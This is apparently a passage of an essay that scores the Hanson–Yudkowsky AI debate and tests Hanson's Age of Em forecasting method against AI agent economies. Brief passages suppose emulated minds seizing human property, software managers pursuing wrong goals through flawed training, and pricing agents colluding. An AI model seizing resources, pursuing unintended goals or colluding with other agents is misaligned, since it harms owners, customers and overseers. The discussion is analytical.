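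Byrnes's main claim is about an algorithm that nobody has yet, so the success of language models can't refute it. He gave a rough range of 5 to 25 years for its arrival. The best early evidence for his claim would be a small group matching leading models at a broad range of intellectual work, using little computing power and no large store of human text.

The scores below cover events through December 2026. Hanson better predicted how AI knowledge would spread, and Yudkowsky better predicted what kind of system would work. Whether an intelligence explosion would be local or distributed is still unresolved.

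| Dispute | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is hand-coded knowledge such as Cyc promising? | Yudkowsky | Models learn from ordinary text instead |
| Will emulation or other AI come first? | Yudkowsky, slightly | AI came first, but neither man was confident in 2008 |
| Will one design handle many kinds of work? | Yudkowsky | Transformers do so |
| Can AI projects share learned content? | Hanson | Rivals copy skills through distillation |
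| Will improvements spread between projects? | Hanson | Labs share a basic design, and many publish their methods |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Hanson | General models start from human text, though they can go beyond it |
| Do computing power or algorithms matter more? | Split | Algorithms drove recent gains, but finding and using them took enormous computing power |
| Does progress take few insights or many? | Split | A few large steps and many small ones both contributed |
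| Will an intelligence explosion be local? | Undecided | Several labs are close together, but AI has only begun to speed up their research |

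## Can one big technology be forecast with the rest of social science held fixed?

In the 2008 debate, Hanson repeatedly relied on ideas that economists had already tested, even when discussing a machine nobody had built. He took the same approach in *The Age of Em*, where he changed the supply of minds, kept the rest of standard social science fixed, and worked out the effects on wages, growth and everyday life. Forecasters could use this method for an economy of AI agents, so they need to know where it fails.

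### The procedure, step by step

Hanson begins by choosing a technology and assuming it has already arrived. In his recorded talk, he contrasted this with projecting trends and with predicting when inventions will appear. He said technologists often predict inventions but tend to think social science is made up, so they don't try to work out what an invention would do to the rest of society.

Hanson then specifies what the technology can do. An em's owner can turn it on or off, copy it, erase it, and run it fast or slow, but can hardly edit it. For everything else, he chooses assumptions simple enough to give a definite answer. He assumes that markets have many buyers and sellers, little regulation and nobody in charge. He describes the new era after people have got used to it, because people in the middle of a transition are anxious and hard to predict. When nobody knows why people do something,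 he assumes they will keep doing it. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that people swear today, so they will probably swear in the future, whatever the reason.

Hanson then goes through the sciences one at a time, applies their basic results, and moves on when a question gets hard. Alexander's *Book Review* quotes a typical case. Studies of tired workers suggest that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent for each minute of work and recovers by 1 percent for each minute of rest. Ten minutes of work therefore requires one minute of rest, so an em should spend about a tenth of its working day on breaks. The same research suggests a break every hour or two, and Hanson concludes that many em tasks will be designed to take about an hour.

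The last step is to check that the answers fit together. A person takes very roughly a tenth of a second to react, so an em running at 1,000 times human speed takes a ten-thousandth. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a signal to go 15 kilometres and back. Hanson gives 15 kilometres as the greatest distance at which such ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality. Ems who work together must therefore live close together in hot, crowded cities, and he expects cooling pipes to fill about half of those cities' volume.

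His growth forecast also limits travel. If the economy doubles every month, money tied up for a year in a trip to Mars has to return 4,096 (2^12) times the original sum to match an investment at home. A forecaster who predicted both monthly doubling and a rush to colonise Mars would have made a mistake somewhere. Checking for contradictions like this can't show that a forecast is right, though, because an invented world in a novel can also be consistent.

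### Why Hanson prefers old theories

Hanson told Fitch that historians rely heavily on theory to fill the gaps between documents, and that futurists do the same with fewer documents. This was his answer to the common claim that we can't study the future because, unlike the past, it has left no documents. He admitted that someone who builds a large work alone from many fields risks losing touch with reality. To limit that risk, he made one unusual assumption and otherwise used results that most experts in each field accept.

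Hanson has given the same advice to others. His post *Test Near, Apply Far*, as summarised by MinibearRex (2012), advises against inventing concepts that deal only with distant things, and says a concept should first prove useful here, or at least nearby. In *Vet Abstractions*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests collecting examples and testing which abstract claims hold in them, and says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they fail to do this. Anyone can use wheat, air fares or memory chips to check the claim that competition pushes prices towards costs, but in 2008 nobody had a comparable set of cases for a machine that redesigns itself.

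The debate gives this advice some support. In the 2023 scoring, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson did well on whether AI projects would share what they learned, which economists had already seen happen in many other industries. His mistakes about Cyc and general designs were about how minds work, and tested economics would not have prevented them.

The record of long-range forecasting is less encouraging. Hanson cited *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Later scorers judged 80 percent of its predictions about computing and communications correct, and 50 percent of those about other technology. Alexander replied that most of Hanson's examples looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and predicted single numbers rather than whole societies. He thought the only comparable project was a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins, and judged eight of its 28 predictions at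 least somewhat correct.

Watkins expected English to lose the letters C, X and Q. Alexander blames this mistake on the assumption that people move towards whatever is most efficient. Hanson makes the same assumption when he predicts that ems will adopt prediction markets and new kinds of auction. Alexander's warning seems right to me for institutions, but much less so for prices. Dropping a letter helps only if nearly everyone does it, whereas the first employer to hire a cheaper worker saves money immediately. Competition can therefore be a much better guide to what AI work will cost than to how companies or governments will be run.

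### Caplan on rigour and resistance

Caplan shares Hanson's aim. He wrote on Econlib (2016) that futurism informed by social science deserves far more attention than it gets, but objected that Hanson had not reasoned carefully enough from his own premise.

In *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked how the book compared with what other academics would produce from simple standard theories. Caplan, answering on Econlib in 2016, ranked it at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at least the 99th for the number of forecasts. He said the whole analysis depends on which people employers would copy, and that no standard theory covers this. Hanson thought the choice of people mattered little for most of the book.

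Caplan had found a real gap, but it is easier to close with AI agents because researchers can test the models that developers sell. For example, an economist can study how an agent bargains by having it bargain a thousand times.

Caplan also expected people to obstruct such rapid growth. In his longer review on Econlib, he listed zoning, scarce resources and politics among "literally hundreds of bottlenecks" to an economy that doubles every month. He wrote that even the friendliest governments put up hurdles to technologies that threaten whoever is in power. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that someone could have made the same argument against farming or industry. Obstacles had probably delayed both, but people overcame them, and he thought they would do so again when success might let a city or nation dominate the world.

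This answer is reasonable if many places compete and one of them is willing to go first. But it leaves open how long the delay would last, and Hanson's em era lasts only a year or two. An eighteen-month wait for a cooling-system permit would matter little in the history of farming, but it could take up most of the em era.

Caplan also complained that Hanson gave too little of the book to biological humans, about 2 percent by Caplan's estimate, although they would own most of the wealth and, in his view, be in charge. Hanson replied that very little happens to them during the em era. But ordinary humans also vote, sue and write regulations, so leaving them out makes it easy to assume that nobody will interfere.

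### What else gets invented in the meantime?

Alexander doubted that other technology would stay the same until ems arrived. He argued that engineers usually get a machine to do a job without copying the animal that does it. Cars have engines rather than artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane did not flap its wings. He also thought Hanson had judged AI and emulation by different standards. Hanson set aside large published surveys of AI researchers in favour of his own informal one, but accepted a date for emulation from a few enthusiastic futurists without surveying neuroscientists.

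Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander had accepted nearly all the book's claims on its main subject, what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change. They disagreed about how likely that was and how good it would be, and Hanson claimed less expertise on both questions.

This is a fair defence of a conditional forecast, but even within the scenario, ems would do research faster than we do. The more an invention speeds up other inventions, the sooner a description that holds them fixed will go out of date.

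Forecasts about AI agents can already be out of date by the time they are finished. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task that an agent can do grows about tenfold in a year. Someone who spends a year working out the effects of an agent that can do a day's programming may find at the end that agents can do two weeks of it. A forecast is safer if it relies on properties that stay the same from one version to the next. For example, operators could copy the models of 2023 and can still copy those of 2026, and every copy has needed chips to run on.

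### Do ten likely steps make an unlikely forecast?

*Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* uses the conjunction fallacy to point out another weakness of long forecasts. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but also gives it another way to be wrong. If a forecast has ten independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. With twenty steps it is 12 percent, and with 66 it is below one in a thousand.

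Hanson would not dispute this. He put the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, and claimed only that his analysis would be useful in a fair share of similar scenarios. The two reviewers of the first edition quote his unconditional estimate of that share as at least 10 percent, not 5 percent. The higher figure would double the implied chance that his key assumptions hold, from about one in six to one in three.

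A forecast can be useful even if parts of it are wrong. In the same ten-step example, the chance that at least eight steps are right is 93 percent. But the forecast is of little use if the mistakes are in the important steps. A reader of *The Age of Em* could overlook an error about swearing, but not one about whether ems or other AI came first.

The steps are also not independent, because many of them rest on the same assumptions. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that markets are competitive. If they are, each of the ten steps has a 99 percent chance of being right, and if they aren't, each has only a 9 percent chance. Each step still has a 90 percent chance of being right overall (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09), but the chance that all ten are right is now about 0.9 × 0.99^10, or 81 percent. If one step is right, markets are more likely to be competitive, so the other steps are more likely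 to be right too.

Both examples average nine correct steps, but in the second, correlation makes the mistakes occur together, so there is a 10 percent chance that almost the whole forecast is wrong. With independent steps, that would practically never happen. Caplan's test of five random pages shows the same pattern on a small scale, since half of the claims he rejected failed because of his single assumption about docile ems.

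Caplan made a similar calculation about risk. Ems would live through many generations in one human year, so even a 0.5 percent chance per generation that they seize human property adds up to about 40 percent. That figure implies roughly a hundred generations (1 − 0.995^100 is 39 percent), and he assumes the risk in each is independent. If the first ten generations respect property, that may be because their laws and loyalties are sound, in which case the next ninety are safer than he assumed. But he is right that a small risk can become large when a fast society faces it repeatedly.

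The best protection is to find the assumptions the forecast depends on most. *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* suggests looking for the smallest changes that would transform the outcome. For AI agents, one of the first assumptions to test is that governments stay out of the market.

### Did governments stay out of the market?

In 2026 the American government intervened to limit access to some of the most advanced AI models. According to an October analysis on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on 1 July. OpenAI, at the government's request, at first limited the release of GPT-5.6. A presidential order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to leading models, and it disclaimed any licensing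 requirement. The analysis concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

Many Americans would like more control over AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. In November, Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Neither the poll nor the lawsuit shows that development will stop, but both make it harder to treat a lightly regulated market as the natural starting point.

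Competition nevertheless continued. The price war began in July, and an order to withdraw an American product could not bind Chinese developers of open models. Hanson's assumption therefore held up well for ordinary AI work, where buyers had many models to choose from, but poorly for the few models that governments considered dangerous.

The faster other economies grow, the further a restriction sets a country back. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. At 3 percent annual growth, other countries' economies grow by less than 0.2 percent in that time. If they doubled every month, they would grow by about 55 percent, and a country that imposed the same delay would fall far behind. That supports Hanson's answer to Caplan, but only once a boom has begun. Before then, governments can restrict AI without falling far behind, and this is when they decide whether a boom can start.

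A forecaster can also add regulation to the textbook economic model. Suppose an hour of a language model's work costs $1 to supply and is worth $40 to a buyer. With several sellers, the price should end up within a few dollars of the cost. If the government approves one company's model three months before any rival's, that company can charge close to $40 until the others arrive. Economists have long studied patents and licences, which also limit competition, so the forecaster doesn't need a new theory.

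### Attempts with AI that isn't an emulation

Before *The Age of Em* was published, Hanson had already proposed applying his method to ordinary AI. In May 2015 he sent a three-year plan called "AI as Software Broad Analysis" to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on AI risk. George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary* lists Open Philanthropy as the sponsor and a cost of $264,525 from May 2016.

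Hanson would assume that human-level AI came from the steady accumulation of software tools, with no single company or government in control. He would spend the first year collecting models of what software costs to write, test and adapt to new uses, the second applying them to AI, and the third writing up the results, perhaps as another book. That book has not appeared, but Hanson later wrote posts on narrower questions, including *How Does Brain Code Differ?* and *How Lumpy AI Services?*, which Panickssery lists in the collection *Our Future*.

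The plan sensibly kept the economics of competing firms and dropped the psychology of ems. It also corrected a weakness of the em scenario, whose sudden start is hard to forecast. Hanson expected to say more about the transition because software can be valuable even when it falls short of human ability. Companies were indeed paying billions of dollars for language models well before any model could replace a whole worker.

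The models of software costs would have needed replacing, however, because they would have made general AI look much too expensive. Programmers have to write separate features for ordinary software to handle invoices and contracts, but one large training run produces a language model that can handle both, along with much else that nobody planned. The cost of a language model therefore depends mainly on chips, data and experiments, and far less on the number of separate tasks.

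Alexander tried a different change to Hanson's scenario in *Ascended Economy?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He kept Hanson's assumptions of fast growth and no sudden intelligence explosion but removed the human-like minds. In his example, a battery company replaces its inventor, its workers and finally its chief executive with software, and an automated fund buys its shares. Each step makes business sense. If every company does the same, firms run by software might mostly trade with one another.

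Alexander imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each could buy the other's whole output forever, even if no person wanted any of it. He gave a good reason to doubt that this would happen by design. The first companies must sell to people, the next must sell to those companies, and so on, so human demand should pay for the whole chain. He worried more about small errors adding up. If each of a hundred layers of suppliers served 99 percent of what its customers wanted, the last layer would serve only about 37 percent of what people wanted.

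Alexander keeps the textbook account of profit, ownership and demand, but his scenario needs a new account of how firms behave. When managers fail to serve shareholders, economists usually blame the managers' own interests, such as an easy life or a bigger office. A software manager may have no such interests and still pursue the wrong goal because its training or instructions were slightly off. Bonuses and share options, the usual remedies, would not correct that error.

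Markets among programs can also go wrong in ways that a simple supply-and-demand diagram leaves out. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that accidentally raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. This can happen if one program always charges 25 percent more than its rival, the rival always charges 1 percent less than the first, and neither checks whether anybody is buying. Each full round then raises both prices by about 24 percent, so a $100 book passes $20 million in 58 rounds.

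The collusion in Anthropic's pricing game is more familiar, and economists already have theories of it. They mainly need to replace the belief that such agreements are hard to reach and keep.

### When each step works for AI agents

Some readers of Hanson's drafts rejected any such forecast because, they said, nobody can predict creatures much smarter than themselves. In *Finale*, the book's closing chapter, he answers that this would mean social scientists can't predict people cleverer than themselves, which seems wrong to him. Economists can predict that a tax on diesel will reduce sales to haulage firms, even if every haulier understands the business better than they do, because the prediction depends on what hauliers want and what diesel costs. Such predictions should work for very capable agents too, if we know what the agents, or the people who instruct them, are trying to achieve.

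| Step | Condition for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Choose one technology | No other invention changes the answer before the date of the forecast |
| Fix its properties | They are properties that last from one model to the next, or the forecaster tests each new model |
| Assume competition and little regulation | Buyers can choose among several sellers, and no single government can remove them all |
| Apply textbook results | The results depend on prices and incentives, and not on workers being human or making separate mistakes |
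| Check that the answers fit | The forecaster goes back and changes earlier steps when they don't |

The last two conditions are the easiest to overlook. Suppose 10,000 small firms replace their bookkeepers with AI agents that cost a few hundred dollars a year. Each firm has a 1 percent chance per year of an error that costs it $50,000. Together the firms lose an average of $5 million a year, or $500 each, and they buy insurance.

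Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance per year of a bookkeeping error that costs $50,000. If the errors are independent, as they roughly are with human bookkeepers, about 100 firms have one each year and the number almost never passes 130, so an insurer can manage with $6.5 million in reserve. If every firm uses the same model, a single fault can affect all of them at once, and the firms lose $500 million in one year out of 100 and nothing in the others. The average loss is the same, but the insurer now needs a reserve of $500 million. If holding that money costs 5 percent a year, the insurer has to charge each firm another $2,500 a year.

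The textbook result about prices was right, because the bookkeeper is very cheap. The usual result about insurance fails, because spreading a risk over many customers doesn't help when they all have accidents on the same day. Together, these results also conflict with the idea that the best model will take the whole market. A firm that pays $3,000 to insure a bookkeeper that costs a few hundred dollars would pay more for a slightly worse model that few others use.
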